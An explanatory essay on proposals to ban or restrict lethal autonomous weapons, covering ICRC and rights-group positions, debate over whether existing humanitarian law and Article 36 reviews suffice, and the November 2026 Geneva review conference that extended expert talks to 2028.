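The ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest, according to A News. It contrasts these weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. The ban on unpredictable weapons follows from the duty to forecast harm, because a commander who can't predict what a weapon will attack can't estimate how many civilians it will hurt.

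However, every weapon is unpredictable to some degree, so the treaty would need a threshold. Artillery shells can miss, but they mostly land near the point the gunners chose, whereas a recognition error can send a drone to the wrong truck anywhere in its search area. A workable rule might limit how far, and for how long, a weapon can depart from what its commander has foreseen. That would prohibit a drone that searches a town for a day, but perhaps not one that attacks ships in a small area of open sea.

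The ban on targeting people has a different justification. People's legal status can depend on what they are doing or intend to do, which makes the forecast especially difficult. The ICRC also holds that people should never delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. That objection would apply even to very accurate machines, so evidence about accuracy can't settle it.

Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls for a new treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others. The three groups warn of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability. The accountability problem resembles the responsibility gap for self-driving cars. The groups also want governments to act before armies depend on these weapons. A ban is harder to introduce once armies have bought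 the weapons and planned around them, so this argument doesn't require proof that current systems fail.

### Whether existing law is enough

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient (Dias, 2026, *ONU prepara regras para controlar desenvolvimento de 'robôs assassinos' até 2028*). Their argument has some force because the law already forbids attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. A commander who releases a drone over a town without a reasonable basis for forecasting the harm arguably already breaks the law. Article 36 also requires countries that have joined the Protocol to examine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances.

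But Article 36 doesn't specify which tests a learned system must pass or what error rate is too high, and it doesn't require countries to publish the results. It also doesn't specify how much retraining makes an approved system a new weapon. This matters because an update can change how a system behaves, as one did with Waymo's cars around school buses. Existing law requires attackers to foresee excessive harm but gives little guidance on how to establish that a machine can help them do so. A new instrument could add that guidance without banning anything.

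Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, replies to critics of autonomous weapons that human soldiers are also bad at foreseeing harm. Soldiers have to predict it while tired, frightened or angry, and often with poor information. Even the planners of the 1991 air campaign, who had time and staff, may have been unable to foresee all the effects of cutting off a country's electricity. If the alternative to a machine is a person, it makes little sense to reject the machine for failing a standard that people also fail.

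This is a good reply to anyone who compares machines with an ideal commander, but it doesn't show that machines foresee harm better than people do. A lower average injury rate is a good argument for robotaxis, but the same argument can't yet support autonomous weapons because they have no comparable record. People can also learn from a single case. Once planners understood what the power cuts of 1991 had done to civilians, they could choose different targets in the next war. A model fitted to records of strikes would learn this only if somebody had recorded the later deaths and linked them to the strikes.

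Human weakness is also a reason to use learned systems in a more limited way, letting software cancel an attack but not start one. Suppose people approve 100 attacks, 5 of which are mistakes. A program that catches 60% of the mistakes and wrongly blocks 10% of the other attacks would leave 2 mistakes and block 9 or 10 lawful attacks. Armies might object to losing those lawful attacks, but no machine would choose whom to kill. The separate check that stopped most harmful robot movements in EnvTrap works on the same principle. However, people might approve attacks less carefully because they trusted the program to catch their errors.

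### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries. The treaty already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. When the previous review conference ended, the ICRC (2021) called the conference's decisions on autonomous weapons missed opportunities and hoped for a path to binding rules the following year.

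In early September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A group of government experts had also agreed on elements for a possible set of rules, without deciding whether they would be legally binding. In October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

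The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November after overnight talks. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

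Military powers were divided among themselves. According to Antena 3, China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol or were open to one, while Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but described the American delegates as looking for a compromise.

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate". The conference instead gave the government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are due to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a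 binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted another missed opportunity. Dias, writing on 1 December, reports no further step.

Countries that don't want to wait could start negotiations in the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Governments banned cluster munitions in 2008 by negotiating outside the Convention's consensus process. A treaty made this way would bind only the countries that joined it, and those that opposed binding rules in Geneva would probably stay out.
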